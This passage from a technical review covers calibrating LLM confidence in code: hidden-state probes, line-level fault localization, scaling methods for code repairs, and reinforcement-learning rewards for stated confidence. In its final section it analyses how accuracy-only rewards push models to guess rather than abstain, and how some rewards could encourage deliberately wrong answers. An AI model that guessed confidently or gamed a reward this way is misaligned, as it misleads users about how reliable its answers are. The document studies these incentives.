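On LiveCodeBench the probes work well, and their outputs are useful as probabilities. Qwen3-Coder's last-token probe has a BSS of 0.48 without any scaling. On BigCodeBench the best single-token probe reaches a BSS of only 0.11 with the short instructions, and 0.14 with longer prompts that include usage examples. On LiveCodeBench, the LSTM, which reads the whole sequence, did worse than the best single-token probe for all four models.

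When probes are transferred to LiveCodeBench, their AUROC falls by 0.08 to 0.13. It falls by less on BigCodeBench, but scores there were already low. Moving between kinds of library within BigCodeBench lowers AUROC by only about 0.02 on average, so the probes learn something that carries over. But Klassert reports only AUROC for the transfer tests, and a probe that still ranks well on new code can give badly wrong probabilities.

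A high score for whole programs also doesn't mean that the probe has detected an error. Qwen3-Coder's probe already has an AUROC of 0.86 at the first token of the response, before the model has written any code. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, probed only the last token of the prompt and got an AUROC of 0.88 on 444 LiveCodeBench tasks with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Prompt length alone gave 0.66, and removing its linear effect from the hidden states lowered the probe's score only to 0.84. Neither probe has a faulty line to find at these points, so both must be predicting that the problem is too hard for the model.

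Comparing programs written for the same problem removes this shortcut. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, took pairs of correct and incorrect programs for the same task and looked for the direction in hidden-state space along which the two differ most. They then scored new programs by their position along that direction. This score was better than token likelihood or stated confidence at picking the correct program from four candidates. But the best accuracy was only 41% to 63%, depending on the model and benchmark, compared with 25% for guessing.

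The programs in such a pair usually differ in style and variable names too, which could obscure the signal. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, therefore built pairs that differ only in a bug, using 20 kinds of small edit such as replacing `==` with `!=`. On BigCodeBench, a direction learned from these pairs separated them accurately but did not work for ranking the benchmark's candidate programs, which suggests that artificial bugs are a poor substitute for models' own mistakes.

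### Line labels from repaired programs

Klassert labels real failures much as Gros and Devanbu do, by comparing each failing program with a repaired version. Klassert gives Nemotron-3-Nano the problem and the failing program, and tells it to change as few tokens as possible. The model has up to four attempts, and Klassert keeps the first repair that passes the tests. Changes to whitespace and comments don't count.

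Klassert checked 100 labelled samples by hand and found that the labels matched the visible fault in nearly 90% of them. The labels cover only LiveCodeBench programs written by Qwen3-Coder and GPT-OSS-20B, and they leave out failures that Nemotron could not repair.

Many of the repairs are large. By the thesis's counts, Qwen3-Coder's failing programs average about 25 lines, about 10 of which are labeled wrong. More than half of these programs have more than three lines labeled wrong. Some of them must have needed a different algorithm, but other labels probably reflect unnecessary rewriting, because the first passing repair is not necessarily the smallest.

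### Wrong lines among correct and incorrect programs

The thesis tests the line probes on three versions of the data. The first contains correct programs and failing ones with at most three wrong lines, the second adds failing programs with larger faults, and the third contains failing programs only. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged lines that are wrong) with recall (the share of wrong lines that the probe flags), and 1 is perfect. These are the results for the LSTM, which here reads one line at a time:

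| Data | Model | Wrong lines | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs and small faults | Qwen3-Coder | 1.2% | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.3% | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Correct programs and all faults | Qwen3-Coder | 13.5% | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| | GPT-OSS-20B | 1.4% | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Failing programs only | Qwen3-Coder | 41.6% | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| | GPT-OSS-20B | 17.1% | 0.73 | 0.40 |

The F1 scores for failing programs use the best of nine thresholds, and the other scores use a threshold of 0.5. This explains little of the difference, because Qwen3-Coder's score in the third row rises only from 0.28 to 0.29 with the best threshold.

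AUROC hardly changes between the versions, while F1 changes enormously. The reason is the base rate. Suppose a probe flags two thirds of the wrong lines and one third of the correct ones, which is roughly what a probe with these AUROC values can do. Applied to 1,000 lines, it gives:

| | 1.2% of lines wrong | 42% of lines wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong lines flagged | 8 of 12 | 280 of 420 |
| Correct lines flagged | 329 of 988 | 193 of 580 |
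| Flagged lines that are wrong | 2.4% | 59% |
| Unflagged lines that are wrong | 0.6% | 27% |
| AUROC of the flags | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| F1 | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| BSS with perfect calibration | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The probe distinguishes faulty lines from correct ones equally well in both columns. But when errors are rare, a programmer who checks the lines it flags has to read 337 lines to find 8 faults. Perfect calibration would not help much, because the confidence that a line is correct would be 97.6% for flagged lines and 99.4% for the rest.

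The line probes also fail to exploit an easy source of skill. About 78% of the correct lines in Qwen3-Coder's full data are in passing programs. If one simply gave every line the score of a whole-program probe with an AUROC of 0.90, the line-level AUROC would be roughly

$$0.78\times0.90+0.22\times0.5\approx0.81.$$

This is higher than the best line probe in the thesis achieves on these data (0.76), even though it cannot distinguish between two lines of the same program. The estimate is rough, since programs differ in length and the labelled failures exclude those that Nemotron could not repair. Still, it is a good reason to assess the program first and then look for the faulty line, as Klassert recommends.

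### Ranking the lines of a failing program

For the last test, Klassert ranks the lines of each failing program by score and counts how often at least one wrong line is among the first one, two or three. The best probe scores every token and gives each line its highest token score.

| Method | Qwen3-Coder: top 1 / 2 / 3 | GPT-OSS-20B: top 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest token score in the line | 62% / 72% / 81% | 49% / 61% / 71% |
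| Score from the line's last token | 57% / 65% / 74% | 34% / 53% / 62% |
| Random order | 38% / 51% / 59% | 19% / 31% / 38% |

The 81% is the thesis's best result for locating faults, but random order already gives 59%. With 10 wrong lines out of 25, three lines picked at random will probably include at least one of them. GPT-OSS-20B's 71% is the stronger result, since chance would give only 38%. But it is less certain because, judging by the percentages, its test set had only 79 programs, compared with 344 for Qwen3-Coder.

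Random order is a weak baseline, because import statements and function headers are probably seldom wrong and long lines have more tokens that a repair could change. Scoring each line by its highest token score also favours long lines, which have more chances at a high value. Ranking lines by length would have shown how much of the gain comes from line length. Klassert doesn't compare the method with this ranking, with token probabilities, or with asking a model to name the faulty line.

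Such rankings may not need line labels. *Where's the Bug?* (2025) describes a probe trained only to predict whether a piece of code contains a bug. The probe combines the tokens' vectors using learned weights, and training tends to put more weight on the tokens that reveal the bug. These weights are then used to rank all the lines.

A programmer can use a ranking to decide where to start, and it can also direct a model's next repair attempt. But a ranking gives only an order, not calibrated probabilities. It also puts some line first in every program, including a correct one. Klassert evaluates the ranking only on programs that have failed their tests, so the results don't show how the two stages would work together when the first one wrongly flags a correct program.

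In this case the scores cannot be calibrated as they stand, because of how Klassert trained the probes. To stop them from ignoring the rare wrong lines, the training loss gives each wrong line extra weight, equal to the number of correct lines per wrong one. For a line with probability $p$ of being wrong and a weight of $w$, the score that minimizes the expected loss is

$$s=\frac{wp}{wp+1-p}.$$

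For Qwen3-Coder's small faults, $w$ is about 81, so a line with the average 1.2% chance of being wrong should get a score of about 0.5, and a line with a 5% chance should get 0.81. These scores should not be read as probabilities. One could convert them to probabilities by reversing the formula, since $w$ is known, or by fitting a Platt curve, but the thesis reports no Brier score or calibration error for lines. The resulting probabilities would mostly be close to the base rate, as in the example with 1,000 lines.

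### Confident tokens in failing programs

A trained probe would be unnecessary if a few improbable tokens were enough to identify a failing program. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested this with four open code models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote one program for every task in HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench. For each program, the researchers averaged the lowest tenth of the token probabilities. The table gives the mean of these averages for passing programs, then for failing ones.

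| Model | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.54 / 0.53 | 0.60 / 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 0.64 / 0.61 | 0.61 / 0.59 | 0.51 / 0.50 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 0.68 / 0.63 | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.58 / 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.62 / 0.56 | 0.48 / 0.44 | 0.46 / 0.57 |

The gaps on HumanEval+ are statistically significant for all four models, but small compared with the spread between programs. If the values are roughly normally distributed, CodeLlama's gap on HumanEval+ corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.68, and OpenCoder's gap on MBPP+ to 0.53.

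On BigCodeBench the pattern reverses for CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder, which are more confident in their failing programs than in their passing ones. When Rathnasuriya and Yang kept only the tenth of programs with the highest average confidence, none from either model passed. These two models also have the lowest pass rates on BigCodeBench, 6.5% and 8.2%. Confidence varies about twice as much among their failing programs as among their passing ones, and the mean for failing programs is well above the median, so a group of failures with extremely high confidence probably causes the reversal. Very repetitive output would have this effect, but Rathnasuriya and Yang don't investigate the cause.

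Platt scaling corrects the level of these numbers and little else. For CodeLlama's average token confidence on BigCodeBench, it lowers the Brier score from 0.856 to 0.061, but the resulting BSS is only 0.001. The highest BSS for any model and measure, with either of two calibration methods, was 0.04.

The study compares whole programs, so its evidence about lines is indirect. The least confident tokens of a failing program could still be in its faulty line. Gros and Devanbu's line-level AUROC of 0.61 for the lowest token probability suggests that this happens somewhat more often than chance. The newer study does rule out, at least for models of this size, a fixed threshold that works for every model and kind of task.

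Rathnasuriya and Yang also found that, on HumanEval+, the models' hidden states for failing programs spread over more directions than those for passing ones in many middle and later layers. They present this finding as exploratory. Longer programs have more hidden-state vectors, which tend to spread over more directions, and the paper reports no adjustment for length.

### What highlighting does for programmers

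The value of marking code depends on what programmers do with the marks. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, remains one of the few controlled tests of this. The 30 participants worked at a large US technology company and knew Python, though 16 of them had never used an AI code completion tool. Each had to correct three faulty completions by Codex, an early OpenAI code model, with up to ten minutes for each. For each participant, one completion had no highlights, one had highlights on tokens whose generation probability was below 0.694, and one had highlights on tokens that a programmer would probably edit.

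The predictions of edits came from six other programmers, who corrected each completion before the main study. The researchers highlighted the tokens that at least four of them had changed. The two kinds of highlighting covered almost the same amount of text, 205 characters for generation probability and 203 for likely edits.

| Measure | No highlights | Generation probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
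| Mean time in minutes | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Reached the time limit | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Unit tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Participants were significantly faster with highlights based on likely edits than with highlights based on generation probabilities, but the advantage over no highlights was only marginal ($p=0.066$). The differences in tests passed were not significant. Highlights based on generation probabilities brought no benefit on any measure. They often marked correct code, such as the start of a function or a new variable name, and one participant reported ignoring them because there were so many.

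Highlighting also changed what people edited. They left 35% of the tokens marked as likely edits unchanged, compared with 54% of the same tokens when nothing was highlighted. For tokens with low generation probability, they left 74% unchanged with highlighting and 77% without. So people followed the highlights when the marked tokens looked wrong, rather than editing whatever the tool marked.

The likely-edit highlights are close to the best any localization method could do, because they come from people who had already repaired the same code. They still saved less than a minute on average, although the time limit probably hides part of the effect. A probe that puts a correct line first in 38% of failing programs would presumably help less, and one that is wrong on about 97% of the lines it flags would be worse than the generation probabilities that participants ignored. Some of the errors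 were also of a kind that current models rarely make. One completion mixed in syntax from another programming language, and most of the likely-edit highlights were in that task.

There was also a hint of overreliance. In one task, deleting the single highlighted character was enough to pass the tests but left an edge case wrong. Three of the nine participants with that highlight made this mistake, about the same share as in the other groups, but they submitted their code sooner, after 6.8 minutes on average versus 9.1 and 7.5. The sample is far too small to tell whether the highlight caused overreliance.

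In the interviews, participants preferred shading to exact probabilities, and most disliked a single score for the whole program because it did not help them find the error. They also wanted to know why the tool had marked a token and what to do about it. *HiLDe* (2025), a later programming interface, addresses this request. It takes into account whether an alternative token would change the code's meaning, and shows the programmer the alternatives with a short explanation of each.

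## Confidence in program repairs and other code edits

A model that fixes a bug often returns the whole piece of code, most of it copied unchanged from the input. The methods in this section give one probability for the whole edit, because the user has to decide whether to accept it. Early attempts combined the probabilities of all the tokens, which worked badly for repairs. A newer method uses only the least certain tokens and fits separate calibration curves to different kinds of edit.

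### One score and one curve for the whole output

In *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (2024; presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2025), Spiess, Gros and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2-16B on writing short Python functions, completing 1,988 lines in real Python projects, and fixing single-line bugs. Of the bugs, 120 came with tests. Fixes for another 3,000 could only be checked for an exact match with the developers' own.

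Two of the confidence measures were the average and the product of the token probabilities. The other two were reflective: a probability that the model wrote down, and P(True), from Kadavath and colleagues.

Before scaling, almost none of these confidence scores did better than always predicting the base rate. Only 52% of completed lines with an average token probability above 90% passed the tests. GPT-3.5 fixed 19% of the 120 bugs that had tests, but the ECE on those bugs was 0.73 for its average token probability and 0.60 for its written confidence.

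Fitting a separate Platt curve for each task and confidence measure reduced the average ECE from 0.32 to 0.03. Much of this improvement came from bucket collapse, in which all the confidences move to the base rate. After scaling, the best BSS was 0.15 for functions and 0.09 for lines, but only 0.05 for repairs. Scaling could help little with repairs because the confidences poorly distinguished correct repairs from incorrect ones, with AUROCs from 0.43 to 0.67.

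Examples of similar cases helped more on line completion. Spiess and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 five earlier completions, and whether each was correct, before it judged a new line. The scaled BSS rose from 0 to 0.15 when the examples were similar to the new line, but randomly chosen examples made no difference. They did not try this on repairs.

### Why an average hides the token that matters

In a hypothetical example, a model fixes an off-by-one error in a function of 100 tokens. It copies 99 tokens, each with probability 0.99, and changes one comparison operator. The table compares a model that assigns the new operator a high probability with one that does not.

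| Score for the whole edit | New token at 0.95 | New token at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 0.990 | 0.983 |
| Geometric mean | 0.990 | 0.978 |
| Lowest probability | 0.95 | 0.30 |

The average falls by less than 0.01, although the second fix is much more doubtful. If the copied tokens had a probability of 0.98 instead of 0.99, the average would fall by more than that, for reasons unrelated to the fix.

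Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, propose three scores that avoid this dilution. (They are a different group from the Lin and colleagues who wrote about uncertainty in agents.) Let $p_t$ be the probability of token $t$ in an output of $T$ tokens. The first score is the minimum:

$$P_{\min}=\min_{t\le T}p_t$$

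A single odd token can make the minimum misleadingly low, so another score averages the $K$ lowest probabilities, with $I_K$ the set of those tokens:

$$P_{\text{low-}K}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t\in I_K}p_t$$

An algorithm chooses $K$ separately for each output by sorting the probabilities from low to high and finding the point where the rising curve flattens out.

The remaining score, attention-weighted uncertainty, uses the same average but chooses the tokens differently. It takes the $K$ tokens with the highest values of

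$$w_t(1-p_t),\qquad w_t=1+\sum_{j=t}^{T}\tilde A_{j,t},$$

where $\tilde A_{j,t}$ estimates how much attention the model pays to token $t$ when it processes token $j$. An uncertain token therefore counts for more if the rest of the output depends on it.

None of the three scores compares the output with the input, so they single out the edited tokens only when those are also the least probable. A few tokens in each output have much lower probabilities than the rest, but Lin and colleagues don't check how often these are the edited ones. A diff would identify the edited tokens directly, and a score computed only on them would be an obvious comparison with the three.

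Users also cannot locate the fault from these scores, because the token probabilities are used only to improve the score for the whole edit. Gros and Devanbu instead gave each line its own confidence.

### A separate curve for each group of similar edits

Global Platt scaling converts a raw score $s$ into a confidence $\sigma(ws+\beta)$, with the same $w$ and $\beta$ fitted to all the examples of a task. This assumes that every kind of edit with a score of 0.4 is equally likely to be correct, which may be false. A token might have a low probability because the model doesn't know the right fix, or because several fixes would be equally good.

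Local Platt scaling fits a curve to each group of similar edits:

1. An embedding model turns the input and output of each training example into a vector of numbers, so that similar examples get similar vectors.
2. Another algorithm reduces the vector to 20 dimensions, and the raw score is added as one more.
3. A clustering algorithm finds dense groups of examples and marks isolated ones as outliers.
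4. Each cluster $k$ gets its own slope $w_k$ and shift $\beta_k$.
5. A new edit joins the cluster of its nearest neighbour, and its confidence is $\sigma(w_ks+\beta_k)$. If it counts as an outlier, it gets either the global curve or its unscaled score.

The best settings produced between 3 and 13 clusters per task. The extra computation is one pass through an 8-billion-parameter embedding model for each edit.

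Calibrating by group is an older idea. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) formed groups by clustering in an embedding space or by having the model answer yes-or-no questions about the prompt. Multicalibration requires confidence to be calibrated in many overlapping groups at once, whereas local Platt scaling puts each edit in a single cluster. *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation* (Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges, 2025) applied multicalibration to newly written code, taking into account factors such as problem complexity, code length and programming language.

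### Results on three kinds of edit

Lin and colleagues tested 14 open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. For program repair, the models were given 777 JavaScript and TypeScript bugs to fix, each of which broke a rule of a static analysis tool, which inspects code without running it. Vulnerability repair used 1,041 security faults of the same kind. For code refinement, the models revised code in nine programming languages in response to 900 human review comments.

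Three criteria determine whether an edit is correct. Exact match requires the edit to match the reference text, ignoring whitespace. Edit progress only requires the output to be closer to the reference than the input was, so a half-finished fix can count as correct. Checks passed, which is available only for vulnerabilities, requires the edit to remove the tool's warning without causing a new one.

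The table compares the geometric mean of the token probabilities, one of the two baselines, with their minimum, the best of the three new scores overall. The skill scores are estimates calculated from the models' average Brier scores and success rates, and they exclude cases in which all the confidences fell into one bin.

| Task and criterion | BSS: geometric mean, global | BSS: minimum, global | BSS: minimum, local | ECE of the minimum: global / local |
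|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program repair, exact match | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.05 / 0.03 |
| Program repair, edit progress | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.06 / 0.04 |
| Vulnerability repair, edit progress | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.03 / 0.03 |
| Vulnerability repair, checks passed | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.03 |
| Code refinement, exact match | −0.16 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.15 / 0.12 |
| Code refinement, edit progress | −0.14 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.19 / 0.10 |

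For program repair, most of the gain comes from the choice of score, and local curves add little. Taking the minimum also gives a wider range of confidences than averaging. CodeLlama-70B's best averaged score never gave a repair more than about 0.44 confidence for exact match, so a developer could not use it to pick out fixes very likely to be right. The fine-grained scores with local scaling reached 0.73.

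The minimum was also better at ranking program repairs. Its rank correlation with exact match was between 0.26 and 0.45, compared with 0.13 to 0.39 for the averaged scores. For a model that gets a third of its fixes right, those correlations correspond to AUROCs of about 0.70 to 0.84 for the minimum and 0.60 to 0.79 for the averaged scores.

On code refinement, the averaged scores ranked the edits slightly better than the minimum did but did far worse after scaling, partly because of how Lin and colleagues fitted the curves. Averaged scores lie so close together that only a very steep curve can separate them, and the fitting procedure penalizes steep curves. In the invented example, raising the log-odds by 3 between the doubtful fix and the sure one takes a slope of over 400 for the average, but less than 5 for the minimum. Lin and colleagues could have fitted the curve to the log-odds of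 the scores or weakened the penalty, but they tried neither. Their baseline is therefore weaker than it had to be, and the advantage of the minimum on code refinement is probably overstated.

### Matching the reference and working are different things

None of the criteria in this study involves running the program. The "checks passed" criterion comes closest to measuring whether the fix works, and the minimum barely predicts it. Their rank correlation was between 0.00 and 0.18, which corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.50 to 0.63 for a model with a 60% success rate. The ECE is as low as 0.03 only because most of the confidences are close to the base rate.

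Spiess and colleagues' results for line completion show the same gap more clearly, because they scored the same outputs both for exact match and for passing tests. After scaling, the product of the token probabilities had a BSS of 0.38 to 0.43 for predicting whether a line matched the developers' line exactly, but only 0.07 to 0.09 for predicting whether it passed the tests. Token probabilities estimate what text comes next, so it makes sense that they predict a textual match better than working code. A BSS of 0.20 for exact match on repairs is therefore weak evidence that the score can distinguish a working fix from a broken one.

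### Labelled examples from another project or task

Spiess and colleagues found that a Platt curve could need more than 64 labelled examples to reach a positive skill score, and that results kept improving as the number of examples rose into the hundreds. Lin and colleagues used between 1,615 and 1,917 examples per task.

Curves transfer well between similar tasks. When Spiess and colleagues fitted a curve for the normalized probability of "True" to one collection of short functions and applied it to the other, GPT-3.5's BSS fell only from 0.14 to 0.12. But when they fitted a curve for the product of token probabilities to line completions and applied it to functions, the BSS fell from 0.12 to −1.28. A likely reason is that the product shrinks as the output gets longer. On HumanEval, the product was close to zero for almost every function, although 65% of them were correct, and a curve fitted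 to single lines maps such values to a low probability of correctness.

The code refinement results show that a curve fitted to one set of examples can fail on another set from the same task. The training examples came from an older collection of review comments, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had filtered for quality. The test examples were hand-picked, and Gemini then reworded them and rewrote their code to reduce the chance that the tested models had seen them before. CodeLlama-70B got 52% of the test edits exactly right, but its scaled geometric mean never gave a confidence above about 0.24, and its ECE was 0.31. The confidences averaged about 0.21, presumably because the model got about that share of the training examples right and the curve carried that rate over to the test data.

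Local scaling reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In 24 of the 28 combinations of model and criterion for code refinement, leaving outliers' scores unscaled worked best. Some of the gain may therefore come from not applying an unsuitable curve, rather than from finding a better one.

The local results are also a best case. Lin and colleagues tried 60 combinations of settings for the clusters and outliers and reported the ones that did best on the test data, while global scaling had no such settings to tune. They estimate that 20% to 40% of the new test data, or 180 to 360 labelled edits, is enough to find good settings. A team with that many labels could also fit an ordinary global curve to the new data. Lin and colleagues don't compare the two approaches, so it is unclear whether such a team needs the clusters.

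Koohestani and colleagues also found evidence for fitting calibration curves to local data. They studied more than 24 million interactions in programmers' editors, using whether the programmer accepted a suggestion as the outcome. A general Platt curve did not consistently make confidence scores more useful, but curves fitted to individual users could help when there was enough data on the user. Acceptance is easy to record, but programmers also accept code that later turns out to be wrong.

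When token probabilities are unavailable, a model's stated confidence is easy to ask for instead, but it can be very poorly calibrated for repairs in real projects. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next to patch 125 vulnerabilities in existing repositories and then rate the security of each patch. Only 7% to 16% of the patches were secure, while the average confidence was around 0.8 or higher. The ECE was between 0.70 and 0.73, compared with 0.16 to 0.41 when the same models rated short programs they had written from scratch.

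Some of this error may arise because the prompt, at least for the short programs, told the model to assume that the code passed its functional tests, while the scoring counted programs that failed them as insecure. If the prompt for patches included the same instruction, this mismatch would explain only part of the gap, because just 15% to 41% of the patches that passed the functional tests were secure.

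## Rewarding a model for accurate confidence: RLCR and rewards that encourage wrong answers

A Platt curve corrects a model's confidence without changing the model, and it needs new labelled examples whenever the kind of task changes. Another approach is to train the model to state accurate confidence itself. Reinforcement learning suits this well because the reward depends on the stated confidence and whether the answer is right, so nobody has to supply the right confidence for each question. However, some rewards that look sensible encourage the model to answer wrongly on purpose.

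### Why guessing costs nothing

Under the usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, even a wild guess has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that this holds whatever the model believes. There are finitely many possible answers and one of them is correct, so at least one has a positive chance of being right, and the model does better on average by giving that answer than by abstaining.

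They write about benchmarks, but the usual training reward scores answers in the same way, and developers choose between models by their benchmark scores. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, only one gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gives very little. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

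The classic remedy is to subtract $L$ points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of $p-(1-p)L$, which is positive only if $p$ exceeds $t=L/(1+L)$. With a penalty of 3, for example, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the scoring rule in the question. They tried this on SimpleQA with four frontier models from late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more often when the penalty was larger. But with rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than declining every question. Stating the penalty is of limited help if a model misjudges how often it is wrong.

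### Training the confidence and leaving the answer alone

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) trains a model directly to judge how likely its answer is to be correct. The model answers a question, then receives that answer as part of its input and writes a confidence from 0 to 10, which the method rescales to a probability $q$. The reward is the negative of the logarithmic score. That score has no upper limit, so the method clips $q$ to keep it strictly between 0 and 1. Training reinforces only the confidence, so the model cannot increase its reward by giving a worse answer.

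In the main experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on trivia questions (TriviaQA), then tested it on medical exam questions (MedQA) and common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) as well. They also trained a probe for comparison.

| Test set | ECE: untrained / trained / probe | AUROC: untrained / trained / probe |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.35 / 0.02 / 0.02 | 0.59 / 0.86 / 0.82 |
| MedQA | 0.45 / 0.11 / 0.21 | 0.51 / 0.66 / 0.55 |
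| CommonsenseQA | 0.28 / 0.29 / 0.48 | 0.54 / 0.64 / 0.54 |

Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed at 63.1%. The rise in AUROC there is the more impressive result, because Platt scaling doesn't change how answers rank by confidence and so couldn't have produced it. Before training, the model's stated confidence evidently didn't reflect all of its information about its own errors. On unfamiliar questions, the trained model still separates right answers from wrong ones better than the untrained model does, but its overall confidence can be far from its actual accuracy, as on CommonsenseQA.

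Calibration also varied between models. After the same training, ECE was 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B but 0.15 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.13 for Qwen2.5-7B. The two Qwen models had AUROCs of about 0.9, so most of their remaining calibration error was probably in the scale of their confidence scores and easy to correct afterwards.

Training with the answer held fixed cannot improve the answers. A developer who wants a model that reasons better and also reports accurate confidence has to train it twice, or find a reward that is safe to apply to both the answer and the confidence.

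### One reward for the answer and the confidence

Damani and colleagues propose such a reward. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), adds a Brier term to the usual reward for correctness. With $y=1$ for a right answer, $y=0$ for a wrong one and $q$ for the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R=y-(q-y)^2.$$

At a confidence of 0.9, the reward is 0.99 for a right answer and −0.81 for a wrong one. At 0.5, the rewards are 0.75 and −0.25, and at zero confidence, both are 0.

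One might worry that the model will learn to give answers that are certainly wrong, with a confidence of 0, because its calibration would then be perfect. The paper's main theorem rules this out as a way to maximize the reward. It has two parts:

1. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the probability that the answer is right.
2. Among answers with such honest confidence, the expected reward is highest for the one most likely to be right.

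Both follow from the earlier calculation for the Brier score. If an answer is right with probability $p$, the expected Brier penalty is $p(1-p)$ for honest confidence, and any deviation adds $(q-p)^2$. The expected reward is therefore

$$E=p-p(1-p)-(q-p)^2=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

Only the last term depends on $q$. It is zero when $q=p$ and lowers the reward otherwise, which proves the first part. With $q=p$, the expected reward is $p^2$, and this proves the second part because $p^2$ rises with $p$ between 0 and 1. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, one with a 30% chance earns 0.09, and a deliberately wrong one earns 0 at best.

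The same reward has a natural interpretation in terms of Kalai and colleagues' thresholds, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows. Suppose a user accepts an answer only if its confidence is at least $t$, and scores $1-t$ for accepting a right answer, $-t$ for accepting a wrong one and 0 for rejecting it. Adding up the score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

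$$\int_0^q (y-t)\,dt=qy-\tfrac{1}{2}q^2.$$

Twice this is $2qy-q^2$, which equals $R$ because $y^2=y$. So a model that does well on RLCR's reward does well on average across users who range from accepting any answer to wanting near certainty.

The theorem describes the best possible behaviour, and training may not find it. RLCR's incentive to be right also depends on how likely the model already is to be right. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds 0.10 to the expected reward under plain correctness scoring, but only 0.03 under RLCR ($0.04-0.01$). Raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17 under RLCR. RLCR therefore never rewards a worse answer, but it provides a weaker incentive to improve on questions the model usually gets wrong.

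### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B. For each question, the model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with that answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. During training, it writes 32 responses to the same question, and the algorithm reinforces those whose reward is higher than the group's average.

One version trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs of the supplied text. To create uncertainty, the researchers removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. The main test used 1,000 questions with both relevant paragraphs present. A second version trained on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers.

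For comparison, they trained the same base model on correctness alone and asked it for its confidence. They also estimated confidence in that model's answers using other methods, including a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier, a linear probe on the final layer, and the average token probability of the answer. These are the results after training on HotpotQA. The unfamiliar tasks are six other sets of trivia, mathematics, science and common-sense questions.

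| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy / AUROC / ECE | Unfamiliar tasks: accuracy / AUROC / ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward, stated confidence | 63.0% / 0.50 / 0.37 | 53.9% / 0.50 / 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, linear probe | 63.0% / 0.55 / 0.10 | 53.9% / 0.53 / 0.38 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 63.0% / 0.66 / 0.07 | 53.9% / 0.58 / 0.24 |
| Correctness reward, token probability | 63.0% / 0.72 / 0.36 | 53.9% / 0.60 / 0.42 |
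| RLCR | 62.1% / 0.69 / 0.03 | 56.2% / 0.68 / 0.21 |

RLCR cuts ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowers accuracy by less than one point. The model trained only on correctness outputs a confidence between 85% and 100% for nearly every answer, so its confidence is almost useless for judging whether an answer is right.

The gain is smaller by other measures. RLCR's Brier score on HotpotQA is 0.21, and always reporting the base rate would give about 0.235, so the BSS is only about 0.1. The correctness-trained model's token probabilities discriminate slightly better than RLCR, with an AUROC of 0.72. Their ECE is terrible, but Platt scaling removes that kind of error. Damani and colleagues don't include a scaled version among their baselines, and on HotpotQA it might well have matched RLCR with a tiny fraction of the compute.

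RLCR has a clearer advantage on unfamiliar tasks, where its AUROC of 0.68 is well above that of any alternative. A curve fitted on HotpotQA could not have closed this gap. RLCR is still far from well calibrated on these tasks, with an ECE of 0.21.

A consistency check shows the same weakness. When the model answers a question several times and gives different answers, at most one can be right, so its confidences in them should add up to no more than 1. The sums cluster around 1 on HotpotQA but often exceed 1 on unfamiliar tasks, though by less than when the model is trained on correctness alone.

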